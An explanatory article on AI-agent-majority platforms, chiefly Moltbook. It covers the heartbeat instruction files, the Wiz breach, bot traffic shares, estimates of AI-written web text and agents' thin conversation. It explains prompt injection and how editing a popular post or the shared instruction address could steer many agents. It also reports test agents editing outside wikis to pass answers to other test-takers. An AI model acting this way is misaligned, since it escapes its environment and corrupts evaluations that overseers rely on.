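# Information ecosystems in which most participants are AI agents

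## What an information environment with an agent majority is

An agent-majority environment is a platform or a body of text in which AI agents produce most of the activity or writing. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as reading a page or posting a comment, without a person approving each one. Agents have used the ordinary web for some years, mostly to read it. Since January 2026 they have also had a large forum, Moltbook, which works like Reddit and whose rules allow people only to watch. Most of the evidence about how large numbers of agents behave among themselves comes from Moltbook.

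People built the rest of the web for human readers. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) identifies that assumption in the puzzles that keep programs out of websites, the advertising that funds pages by attracting human attention, and the pages' visual layout. An agent that books a flight or answers a research question for its owner can use a page without the owner seeing the page or its advertisements.

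### Models, agents and what they read

A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It generates text by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous collection of text, the training corpus. In fine-tuning, they train it more briefly on chosen examples, or on ratings of its answers, so that it answers questions and follows instructions.

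Much of a pretraining corpus comes from web crawls. A crawler is a program that fetches a page, stores a copy, and follows the page's links to other pages, where it repeats the process. Developers filter the copies and remove duplicates before training on them.

A trained model works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time, and usually does not learn from what it reads in use. The window has to hold the owner's instructions, the page the agent has just fetched and a record of its recent actions. A surrounding program turns some of the model's output into actions, such as sending a post, and adds the results to the window. Nothing in the window firmly separates instructions from quoted text, so the model may follow a command hidden in someone else's post. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

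On a social platform, what enters an agent's context window depends on the feed, which is the list of posts the platform shows a visitor, and on the ranking system that orders it, usually by some mix of votes and age. Because no visitor reads every post, the order largely determines which posts get read.

### One turn of the heartbeat

Agents on Moltbook run mainly on OpenClaw, free software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published, under another name, in November 2025. It runs continuously on the owner's machine. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts: a gateway that manages connections and runs tools; "skills", which are text files that each define a capability; and a "heartbeat", which wakes the agent on a schedule to run a checklist of recurring tasks.

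An agent joins Moltbook through a skill. Its owner sends it a link to a file named skill.md and asks it to follow the instructions. The agent downloads the files, registers an account with a single request, and gives the owner a link to confirm ownership. The skill.md file also contains an entry for the agent to add to its recurring checklist. Willison (2026) quoted the original entry two days after the launch in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. If four hours or more had passed since the last visit, the agent was to fetch heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server, follow it, and note the time. On 5 February Moltbook shortened the interval to 30 minutes.

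In each cycle, the scheduler fires and the agent downloads heartbeat.md, whose text enters the context window. The agent works through the file's list, requesting the feed, receiving some posts, perhaps commenting on one, and perhaps writing a post of its own. It then does nothing more on Moltbook until the scheduler fires again. A third file, rules.md, sets limits. Since 8 February, it has allowed a new agent three posts, twenty comments and one new community in its first 24 hours. Since 25 February, a new post has also become publicly visible only after its author solves a short mathematical puzzle meant to keep people out.

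These three are instruction files, which thousands of agents fetch and follow. Agents earn nothing by posting. The files contain encouragements such as "be the friend who shows up", and Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute participation simply to language models acting on the text in their context windows.

It is less clear how much an agent remembers from one visit to the next. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a loop with no lasting memory between sessions, whereas *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) lists context accumulated from earlier interactions among the influences on a post. Owners configure their agents differently, so each description may be right for some agents. An agent without memory of earlier sessions cannot recognise an account it answered yesterday, which matters when interpreting how thin the conversation on the site is.

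The post stays on the server. Other agents fetch the feed on their own timers, and some of them vote or reply. The votes make up the post's score, which the feed can use to rank posts. A crawler may copy the page. Months later, a developer may train a model on the copy, and somebody may run an agent on that model.

### Three feedback loops

The attention loop is the fastest of the three loops that this cycle feeds. Votes and comments can lift a post in the feed, where more agents read it, and some of them vote and comment too. Human platforms have the same loop, but among agents the timers determine its speed, and the top post can enter the context windows of thousands of agents that write posts within the same half hour.

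The selection loop runs through systems that select sources based on the text itself, such as a search engine, a retrieval program that supplies passages to a model, or an agent that picks three sources out of thirty. If such a system favors machine-written text over human text with the same content, a tendency researchers call source bias, machine-written pages get more readers. People who publish to gain readers then have a reason to produce more machine-written pages. This loop can operate on the open web without votes or an agent forum.

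In the training loop, crawlers copy what agents write, developers train the next model on the copies, and agents running on that model write more. The risk is model collapse, the loss of accuracy and rare content when developers train successive generations of models on the output of earlier ones. Developers can already download agent-written text for training. Zerhoudi and colleagues have put the 1.3 million Moltbook posts they collected on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and training data.

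Bandara and colleagues use the term "epistemic recursion" for the pattern in which agents consume machine-written content to produce more of it, and knowledge on the web drifts away from its human sources. The term covers two processes. In the first, an agent reads a machine-written page and writes from it, passing the content along through its context window within minutes without changing any model. In the second, training on the page changes the model, and with it every agent that later runs on that model. The remedies also differ, because an operator can interrupt the attention loop overnight by changing the ranking rule, but no one can recall a text from all the crawls that have already copied it.

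### Moltbook from launch to late 2026

The American entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026. He says an AI assistant wrote all of its code. On 30 January, Willison saw 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts counted on its home page. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports more than 150,000 registrations within the first 72 hours and nearly 43,000 posts a day by 31 January. Screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness, or founding a religion with crustacean symbols, spread worldwide. Li attributes the most famous of these episodes largely to human prompting.

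404 Media reported that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on Moltbook, and the security company Wiz had independently found the same flaw. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site's public code contained a key to its database. Such a key is harmless if the database restricts what each visitor can see, but Moltbook had never set up that restriction. Anyone with the key could read 1.5 million authentication tokens (in effect, the agents' passwords), about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, and could also rewrite any post. The ability to rewrite posts is worse than the ability to read private data on a site whose readers are agents, because an intruder who edits a popular post can put text of their choice into many agents' context windows.

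Wiz contacted the site's maintainer late on 31 January, and four rounds of repairs closed the holes in just over three hours. The site went offline for about 44 hours and came back on 3 February with every token reset, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Willison had already pointed out a related danger that repairing the database does not remove. The agents all fetch instructions from one address and follow them, so whoever controls that address, legitimately or not, can instruct them all.

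The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Nothing prevented one person from registering a million more with a simple script. The site did not check that an "agent" was a program, so a person could post by typing out the request that an agent would have sent.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed price, according to The Decoder. A Meta executive said the attraction was a registry "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners", though the breach had shown that roughly this was missing. Existing customers could stay on "temporarily". Within days the site had new terms of service that make users fully responsible for whatever their agents do, Digital Today reported.

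Moltbook was still busy in late 2026, but with far fewer active agents than at its peak. De Marzo and colleagues, whose data run to 6 October 2026, found about 10,000 new posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day. The number of agents active in a given week had fallen more than tenfold from a peak near 124,000 in the launch period, and only a few tens of newly active agents were arriving each day.

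It also has imitators. One is 1F916, a forum "whose citizens are AI agents", according to its front page (quoted in Rheingold, August 2026). But according to the same page, nothing stops a human from posting by hand.

### Four kinds of majority

"Most of the activity" can refer to requests, accounts, posts or pages, and agents can be the majority in one of these without being the majority in another.

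A request is one call from a program to a server, typically for a page. Programs can make most of a site's requests without writing any of its content. Crawlers, for example, generally fetch pages without adding to them. Bandara and colleagues cite figures from the network company Cloudflare showing that, by mid-2025, the AI developer Anthropic's crawler was fetching 73,000 pages for every human visitor it sent back to a site.

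Accounts are easy to count, but the total is easy to inflate. De Marzo and colleagues found that about 185,000 agents had ever posted or commented on Moltbook, 12% of the 1.5 million registered. The actual share may be lower, since the 1.5 million figure dates from the first weeks. By June the site's own counter showed about 2.9 million, which would lower the share to about 6%.

A small share of accounts can write most of the posts. If a forum has 1,000 human members who each post once a week and ten agents that each post at every half-hourly heartbeat, the agents make up 1% of the accounts but write 3,360 of the 4,360 weekly posts, or 77%. Activity on real platforms can be just as lopsided. Li found that four accounts produced 32% of all comments in Moltbook's first days.

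For training, the relevant measure is the share of machine-written pages in a corpus after crawling and filtering. Moltbook had gathered about 4.2 million posts by October. Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes copies of the web, typically collects more than two billion pages in one crawl, so a forum of that size written wholly by agents would make up about 0.2% of the crawl, even if every post had its own page. A corpus can also become mostly synthetic while every account on every platform still belongs to a human, if enough people publish machine-written articles under their own names.

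Moltbook's rules make agents the majority of its account holders, and agents very probably write most of its posts, though a post from an agent's account may contain a person's words.

### Social bots and the "dead internet"

The worry predates language models that can hold a conversation. Through the 2010s, researchers studied social bots, which are automated accounts that post, follow and share on platforms meant for people. According to Li's summary, this work established that bots leave recognisable traces in their timing, wording and connections, and that coordinated groups of them distort political discussion and amplify unreliable content. Its methods assume a population of people with some bots hidden among them. On Moltbook, the task is instead to distinguish agents that run by themselves from those that a person is steering.

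The "dead internet" theory is a much more extreme version of the older worry. Its best-known statement is an early 2021 post on a small web forum, Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe. According to the post, the internet "died" around 2016 or 2017, bots had produced most of its content since then, and the US government and large companies had arranged this to manipulate the public.

No evidence has supported the conspiracy, and much of the rest was impossible at the time. In 2016, programs could repeat slogans and fill in templates, but the first language models that could write a coherent page of prose appeared only in 2019. The one real statistic believers could cite was that, by some estimates, programs already accounted for about half of web traffic. That figure counts requests, including those from search-engine crawlers and programs that check whether a site is still running, so it doesn't show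 who wrote the pages.

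## How much online traffic and text is already automated

Programs now request more web pages than people do, but people still write most of the pages. Most of these programs are not AI agents, and people chose to publish much of the machine-written text.

### Requests

Cloudflare, a network company that relays traffic for its customers' websites, runs a public dashboard called *Worldwide Overview*. It shows the share of requests for HTML pages that come from bots, meaning automated programs of any kind. An HTTP request asks a server for a single file. When a person opens a news article, the browser first requests the page itself, an HTML file, and then every image, font and script the page needs, which can take dozens more requests. Cloudflare's figure includes only the requests for HTML pages, so it is close to the share of page visits made by bots.

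On 3 June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots were making more requests than people. Their share was 57.5%, according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026), and three months earlier he had not expected them to overtake people before 2027. The live figure varies considerably. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* gives about 56%, with a high of 62% in the preceding week. At the end of September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) still put the automated share at more than half, with AI agents the fastest-growing part.

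Agents increase automated traffic because they open far more pages than the people who send them. Someone shopping for a camera might open five tabs, while an agent doing the same task can run ten searches and open the first twenty results of each, or 200 pages in total. If the agent splits the work among several copies of itself, each copy fetches its own pages, often the same ones. Tech Times mentions thousands of pages per task, but as an illustration rather than a measurement. The human share of requests can therefore fall even if people read as much as before.

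Cloudflare's earlier numbers conflict with Prince's claim that the crossover was the first in the internet's history. TechRadar (2025) reported from the company's annual review that bots made half of all requests for HTML pages in 2025, 7% above the human share, even without counting AI crawlers. If the 7% means percentage points, people made about 43% of the requests in 2025, almost the same as their share in June 2026. Prince called the data "a bit messy" and put the crossover some months before his announcement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI agents, bots surpass humans in traffic online, Cloudfare says*. The French technology group Thales dates the crossover to 2023 and puts bots' 2026 share at 53%, Fortune (2026) reported.

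Estimates of bots' share of web traffic depend more on which requests are counted than on the date. In September 2025, FlowingData (2025) cited Cloudflare data that put bots at only about 30% of global web traffic, a figure that probably covers requests for all types of files. For example, if bots make 57 of every 100 page requests and fetch nothing else, while each of the 43 human visits also loads two images, bots make 57% of page requests but only 31% of all requests (57 of 186).

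The share of traffic that comes from bots also varies widely, so a world average is a poor guide to any one place or site. The Jerusalem Post reports that bots make up 75 to 80% of traffic from Iran but as little as 18% of traffic from Israel. Tech Times notes that bots made only about 35% of page views at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, but caused 65% of the traffic that cost the most to serve.

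The share of page requests that AI agents make is unknown, because an agent that drives an ordinary browser on its owner's computer may well pass for a person, but it is probably far below half. Cloudflare (2025) found that Google's main crawler made 4.5% of HTML requests in 2025 and all other AI bots together made 4.2%. Page fetches that a chatbot makes in response to a user grew more than fifteenfold that year, but presumably still fell within the 4.2%. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) attributes 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 to the collection of training data and over 36% to crawlers with several purposes. That leaves at most 12% for crawlers that only index pages for search or only act for a user. These figures cover crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify.

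Cloudflare has a commercial interest in reporting a large share of bot traffic, because it sells tools that let site owners identify bots, block them or charge them. Under its payment scheme, a site answers a crawler's request with a price, the crawler repeats the request with a promise to pay, and Cloudflare settles the bill. Outsiders can't check how Cloudflare separates bots from people without seeing the traffic. Weiss and colleagues estimate that more than 20% of the web sits behind its network, so its data is broad but far from complete. It is believable that bots make about half of page requests or more, since Thales arrived at a similar share, but Cloudflare's figures are less trustworthy to the decimal point.

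### From flagged pages to machine-written pages

A web page doesn't show whether a person or a machine wrote it, so researchers use detectors to count machine-written pages. Some detectors are classifiers, which learn to distinguish human from machine text using labelled examples. Others measure how predictable a text is to a language model, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable. Both kinds miss some machine-written texts and wrongly flag some human ones. A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts it flags, and its specificity is the share of human-written texts it doesn't flag.

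If the true share of machine-written pages is *p*, the detector flags

flagged share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

The first term is the machine-written pages it catches, and the second is the human pages it flags by mistake. Solving for *p* gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

*p* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

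If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 6% of pages as machine-written, the true share is 0.01 / 0.85, or about 1.2%, and roughly five flags in six are mistakes. If it flags 30%, the true share is 0.25 / 0.85, or about 29%, and about one flag in eight is a mistake. A raw count thus exaggerates most when there is little machine text. Low sensitivity has the opposite effect because the detector misses some machine text.

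The correction works for large collections but can't show whether a person or an AI wrote a single text. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the story as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and the matter is unresolved.

### A quarter of the crawlable web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough count so far in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They drew 5.1 million pages in every language from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, keeping only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. Capable chatbots were not in wide use before 2022, so they treated any page crawled before then and flagged as AI-generated as an error, and used these errors to estimate specificity on real web pages. They estimated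 sensitivity from collections of text of known origin.

The main detector, an open model from the company Pangram, often flagged human text and missed machine-written text. Its threshold was set to flag 1% of the human texts in a test collection, but on the pre-2022 web it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. In a large benchmark, it caught 72% of fully machine-written texts in English but only 36% in other languages.

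The corrected estimate is that 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

Most of the growth in machine text comes from sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a domain by how often someone clicking links at random would land on it. Machine-written or machine-edited text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central tier, which includes WordPress, the Internet Archive and the European Union, and on 27.5% of pages in the least central tier. The two lowest tiers, whose sites include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, hold about 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the increase since the end of 2021. Someone clicking at random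 would spend much more time on the central domains than their number of pages suggests, so by a rough calculation from the tier figures, at most about 21% of the pages that person sees would contain machine text.

The estimate varies just as widely by language and type of site. It is 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. It is 29.5% for .com domains and about 6% for American government and university domains.

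The 95% interval that Visokay and colleagues report, 22.9 to 24.4%, is narrower than their own checks support. They ran a second detector on English pages, but its results carry almost no information in their fitted model, so the estimate depends mostly on Pangram, the first detector. No large sample of recent web pages is reliably labeled as human or machine text, so a rise in flags after 2022 could mean more machine text or more mistakes on human text, for instance because people have picked up chatbots' phrasing. The main model lets the detectors' error rates change once, after 2021, and fifteen versions with that assumption and a trend over time gave estimates between 22.3 and 24.2%. In a pilot on a smaller sample, the researchers instead let specificity, the share of human text correctly left unflagged, drift from one crawl to the next. The estimate for the end of the series then fell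 to between 9 and 22%, and the data could not distinguish the two models. About a quarter is the best available estimate, but a much lower figure remains possible.

### Why Pew finds 10% and Graphite 50%

Two other counts from 2026 seem to contradict this one. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the same Pangram detector on 10,000 English pages that Common Crawl collected in July, and it flagged 10% of them. Like Visokay and colleagues' estimate, this figure covers both old and new pages in one snapshot, so it should be compared with the 32.8% for English pages.

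Much of the gap between the two estimates comes from which pages each study counted. Visokay and colleagues excluded the roughly 42% of captures that had too little readable text. If none of those contained machine text, and the same share of English pages was excluded, their 32.8% would fall to about 19% of all English pages. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages flagged without correcting for detector errors. The detector flagged about 1% of their pages from before ChatGPT, which implies a specificity near 0.99. With that specificity and a sensitivity of 0.72, correcting for errors raises their estimate from 10% to nearly 13%.

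That leaves a gap of about six points. The two teams may have set different thresholds, and a stricter threshold misses more machine text. The same detector flagged 1% of Pew's older pages but 4.5% of Visokay and colleagues' older English pages. Visokay and colleagues made a similar conversion and got 13 to 19%, which is above Pew's 10%, although they describe the range as bracketing it. Part of the disagreement remains unexplained.

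Bestvater and colleagues also report a higher figure for pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35% of which showed signs of AI authorship. The Pew Research Center cautions on its methodology page that only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random selection. Pew also notes that Dolezal and colleagues (2026) found the same share among newly published websites in the Internet Archive.

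The highest estimate comes from the marketing agency Graphite, whose *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* classifies 49.9% of English articles published in the first quarter of 2026 as primarily machine-written. The share has stayed near half since early 2025. Graphite took 55,400 articles published since January 2020 from Common Crawl and averaged the verdicts of three commercial detectors. Each detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed, on average, fewer than 2% of articles that Graphite had models write. Graphite did not test the detectors on machine drafts that a person had reworked.

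Graphite measures the flow of new articles, while Visokay and colleagues measure the stock of pages online. Suppose 20 of the 100 pages on a small web are machine-written, and users add 20 more in a year, half of them machine-written. The machine-written share rises to 30 of 120, or 25%, and will keep rising towards 50% as long as half of new pages are machine-written.

But a steady flow can't explain all of the growth. It would make the stock rise more and more slowly as it approached 50%, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that growth nearly doubled just as Graphite's share levelled off. The extra growth probably comes from pages that Graphite leaves out because they are not articles, such as small businesses' service pages. Owners may also be rewriting old pages with a chatbot, which adds machine-edited text without adding new articles.

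None of these studies measures how much text agents publish on their own. A dentist who asks a chatbot to polish her website's text, reads the result and puts it online adds one page to Visokay and colleagues' total, just as an agent does when it posts without asking anyone. Pangram's open detector flagged 94% of one collection of essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a model. It also flagged at least a quarter of the documents in which less than a quarter of the text came from a model. Whether a person or an agent published a text may not matter to developers who filter training corpora with detectors, but a count of agents' activity depends on it, and nobody has yet separated the two on the open web.

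### Accounts

Moltbook's rules allow only AI agents to hold accounts, but the number of accounts is a poor measure of how many independent participants the forum has. The 1.5 million agents registered in the first week belonged to about 17,000 people. By October 2026, at most about 12,000 agents were active in a given week, fewer than the number of owners in the first week. A handful of owners could make an influence campaign or a vote on such a site appear to involve many independent participants.

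No comparable public estimate exists for the large social platforms, whose members are supposed to be people. Visokay and colleagues state that their results don't cover these platforms. Common Crawl can't reach content behind a login, and many platforms block crawlers. The study's main detector also needs at least 50 words, more than many posts and most comments contain. The platforms could make better estimates from their own records of logins, devices and timing. But they sell human attention to advertisers, so they have a reason to report few automated accounts, just as Cloudflare has a reason to report many bots.

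On the open web, bots make most page requests, and did so before agents became common. Machine-written text makes up about half of new English articles but well under half of all pages. If its share of all pages kept growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, it would pass half in late 2029. Among English pages, where the share has been growing by 10.8 points a year, it would pass half in early 2028. Both dates assume linear growth from an uncertain starting level. So far, agents have been a majority only on forums such as Moltbook, which were meant to admit only agents.

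## Attention and conversation on a network of agents

On Moltbook, a few posts and accounts get most of the attention, as on human forums. Conversation is much rarer than on those forums. Agents have written millions of comments, but they seldom reply to a comment or return to a discussion they started.

### Measures of inequality and exchange

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are far more common than they would be on a bell curve. The number of comments on a post is usually heavy-tailed, with most posts getting a handful or none and a few getting thousands. Adult height is not, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Many heavy tails approximately follow a power law, in which the number of posts with *x* comments is proportional to *x*^(−α). A smaller exponent α means that a larger share of posts get very many comments. If α is 2, about one in ten of the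 posts with at least 100 comments has at least 1,000.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally a total is divided. It is the average difference between all pairs of members, divided by twice the mean:

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2 × *n*² × mean).

The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one member has everything. Suppose one post has 91 votes and nine others have 1 each, so the mean is 10. The top post differs from each of the others by 90, and the differences add up to 1,620 if each pair counts in both directions. Dividing by 2 × 100 × 10 = 2,000 gives a coefficient of 0.81.

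Reciprocity is the share of links between accounts that go both ways. Researchers usually draw a link from one account to another if the first has commented on something the second wrote. If Ana comments on posts by Ben and Carla, and only Ben comments on hers, two of the three links (Ana to Ben and Ben to Ana) are reciprocated, so reciprocity is 67%.

### Who gets the attention

De Marzo and colleagues collected the longest record, which covers 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 active agents up to 6 October 2026. They first removed 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded with comments. These were under 1% of the posts but held about half of the stored comments.

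The number of comments on the remaining posts has a heavy tail, with an exponent of 2.22 for posts with at least 100 comments. Reported exponents for Reddit are between 1.7 and 1.9, so very large discussions are somewhat rarer on Moltbook. The numbers of posts and subscribers per community are also heavy-tailed. Posts lose attention as they age. Relative to the comments it already had, a ten-hour-old post gained comments about one-seventeenth as fast as a one-hour-old post, a slightly steeper decline than earlier research found on Twitter.

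Attention is distributed much less equally than posting. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) studied the site's first twelve days and found a Gini coefficient of 0.601 for posting but 0.992 for upvotes. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) followed the site until 29 March and found that the top 1% of post authors received 56.8% of all comments.

One regularity differs from Reddit. There, a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook it has only about six times as many, because upvotes grow with the number of comments raised to the power 0.79. De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations and rejected them all:

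- Larger discussions might attract more downvotes, but downvotes are only 0.31% of all votes.
- Agents might vote for well-known authors whatever the size of the discussion. Well-known authors do get more upvotes, but accounting for their standing barely changed the effect of size.
- Comments might keep arriving after the votes have stopped. When the researchers compared posts of the same age, however, the exponent was still only about 0.67.
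- Arguments might attract replies without upvotes. But upvotes lagged slightly more in discussions where agreement outweighed disagreement.

None of these tests counts distinct commenters. An agent can comment on a post many times but presumably can upvote it only once, so upvotes would grow more slowly than comments if larger discussions had more repeat commenters.

### Comments without conversation

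Zerhoudi and colleagues examined how agents respond to each other's posts, using 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March. About 519,000 of the posts had comments in their data. The post's author never commented in 91.4% of these threads, and nobody replied to any of the comments in 85.6%. Of 1,151,825 links between agents, 37,710 (3.3%) were reciprocated.

The small size of the threads partly explains why so many were flat, since a thread with one comment is flat by definition and the median thread had only two commenters. It doesn't explain the absence of post authors as well, because an author needs only one comment to reply to.

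Comment scores would also give a reader almost no help in finding the best reply in a thread or avoiding a false one. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of comments had no upvotes, and comments across the whole collection received just 1,084 downvotes. Posts received 3.2 million upvotes and 19,340 downvotes, so downvotes made up about 0.6% of votes on posts, compared with a typical 10 to 20% of votes on Reddit.

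Ayan found that 62.8% of posts were transactions not meant for readers, mostly in a scheme called MBC-20. An agent claims units of a cryptocurrency token by posting a short line of code, and a program outside Moltbook reads the line and credits the agent. On 9 February, the busiest day for posting, 96% of new posts were of this kind. Only 8.2% of transaction posts received a comment, compared with 61.3% of posts in ordinary language.

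This changes the meaning of two other findings by Zerhoudi and colleagues. They report that 59.6% of posts got no comment, and that posts of more than 500 words were about five times as likely to get a response as posts of ten words or fewer. Token claims, which are short and ask for no answer, probably explain much of both results. With the claims excluded, there was still little back-and-forth. Ayan found a reciprocity of only 2.69% among the ordinary posts.

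It is less clear how often the comments relate to the posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier trained on human debates and found no argumentative relation between 64.6% of comments and the posts they answered. Disagreement was almost absent, at 0.01%. They also calculated that a comment and its post shared on average 3.2% of their combined vocabulary, and concluded that comments were generic.

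Both measures can miss a relevant comment. A joke or a word of thanks may be on topic without supporting or attacking a claim. Vocabulary overlap is also low whenever a comment is much shorter than the post. A comment of 20 different words, all taken from a post of 147 different words, would score only 14%. Ayan used a better test, comparing real pairs of posts and comments with random pairs. A language model converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the average similarity was 0.182 for real pairs and 0.117 for random ones. The gap shows that some comments respond to their posts. Ayan takes it as proof that commenting agents read the posts, but it is small enough that many comments could fit under almost any post.

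Agents bring in little from outside Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that over 80% of the 971,325 links in posts and comments led to the platform's own infrastructure, though the two domains they name as internal, clawhub.ai (48.4%) and moltbook.com (10.0%), account for only 58.4%. Wikipedia received 290 of the links.

Communities do little to organise the material by subject. Zerhoudi and colleagues judged that 12 of the 863 communities large enough to assess kept to a subject. Posts in the chess community covered a wide range of subjects other than chess.

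### How human-looking curves arise without conversation

From the first days, the network of replies on Moltbook had a structure also found in human friendships. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analysed 6,159 agents over three and a half days and found that any two were, on average, 2.91 links apart. Agents who had replied to the same account had often replied to each other as well. A network with such short chains and tight local clusters is called a "small-world" network.

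Yet 93.5% of the comments in the same data received no reply, and 34.1% of all messages were exact duplicates. One cryptocurrency advertisement appeared 2,050 times, and a comment beginning "this hits different" appeared 1,557 times. Holtz attributes 16.1% of all messages to seven templates, although the counts listed for them add up to about 7.5%. Canned and thoughtful comments alike add a link to the network and raise the post's comment count by one.

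An extreme case shows why we can learn so little about conversation from such aggregates. Imagine that a thousand agents start up, comment on the post at the top of the feed without reading each other's comments, and shut down. One author has received all the comments, so the Gini coefficient is close to 1. Any two commenters are two steps apart, through that author, and reciprocity is zero.

Real agents produced a heavy tail in a similar way on a small wiki. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied agents that OpenAI was testing on timed questions in May and June 2026. The agents found that they could edit several small German wikis from inside their test environments, and they began leaving questions and answers there for other agents taking the same test. Each agent ran for an hour or two and kept no memory afterwards.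 It could find a page by guessing its name or by checking the wiki's list of latest edits.

Agents chose pages roughly in proportion to the space each page took up in that list. If a page accounted for 20 of the last 100 edits, about a fifth of the agents choosing from the list wrote on it next. Popularity mattered much less. Among equally visible pages, those with a few previous writers attracted about 2.3 times as many newcomers as the least-used pages, but pages with fifty attracted no more than pages with a few.

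The researchers then simulated agents that opened a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picked a random line from the last 100 edits. In the simulation, 19% of pages attracted at least five writers and 0.5% attracted at least forty. The real shares were 21% and 0.7%. Each edit puts a page back at the top of the list, where the next agent is more likely to pick it, so a few pages attract many writers even though the simulation doesn't represent page quality.

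Moltbook's feed can also rank posts by votes, so this model may not explain its tail. But the wiki shows that a population can concentrate its attention on a few pages without judging their content.

### How far the comparison with people holds

Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* that measuring agents against people is of little use because their motives and communication styles differ. This is a good reason not to treat every difference from Reddit as a fault. But calling Moltbook human-like or hollow already compares it with human networks, so it matters whether the figures are comparable.

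Estimates of reciprocity depend heavily on what counts as a link:

| Study | Period (2026) | What counts as a link | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | a reply to another agent's post or comment | 19.7% |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | a direct comment on another agent's post | about 1% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | an interaction between two agents | 3.3% |
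| Ayan | 27 January–29 March | a comment on another agent's post | 2.69% |

When one agent comments on another's post and the post's author replies to the comment, Holtz counts a link in each direction. Price and colleagues and Ayan count only the link from the commenter to the author, because they count replies to posts but not replies to comments, so they miss the most common kind of two-way exchange. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 19.7% and the other figures. A decline in sociability over time is a poor explanation, since Ayan's weekly figures stay near 2.7% throughout.

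The human baselines have the same problem. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their 3.3% with 30 to 60% in human online communities and 22% on Twitter, but the Twitter figure is the share of connected pairs of users who followed each other, and doesn't measure comments. Following someone back takes one click, and the follow lasts until someone undoes it.

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro et al., 2026) avoided this by applying the same measures to both platforms. It compared Moltbook up to 31 July with Reddit between January and July 2008, just after Reddit began letting users create communities. The pattern in which one account comments on two others and gets no reply from either was much more common on Moltbook, while patterns with mutual exchange were more common on Reddit. Only 25% of Moltbook's active agents ever commented, compared with 41% of Reddit's active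 users. Posts in Moltbook's communities also matched the communities' names less well than posts on Reddit did, and the mismatch grew over the six months.

This is the best evidence that agents converse less than people do, and it covers a period well past Moltbook's launch. But it compares Moltbook with only one young forum from 2008, which was growing while Moltbook was losing members. Most of Moltbook's accounts were active for less than two weeks, so there was little time for anyone to answer them.

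Some of the apparent lack of conversation may be due to incomplete data. Moltbook's interface returns at most 100 comments per request, and Zerhoudi and colleagues' main crawl captured only part of the nested replies, though they collected 7,243 busy threads again in full. De Marzo and colleagues used only posts with fewer than 100 comments for this question, which excludes the largest threads and about 62% of all comments. They found that just 13.2% of discussions with at least 25 comments were flat. These discussions typically reached three levels, but ten times as many comments meant only about a quarter more depth.

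The 13.2% is compatible with Zerhoudi and colleagues' 85.6%, which includes threads with one or two comments. It doesn't show whether authors have started returning to their posts. Since about 1 March, the checklist that agents download has put answering activity on their own posts first, but Zerhoudi and colleagues' data end too soon after that to show a lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues' later data show that discussions are nested but not who wrote the replies. In an August thread that Di Ciocco and colleagues print to illustrate their data, a post with 2,273 comments has a reply from its own author, but one thread can't show how common such replies are.

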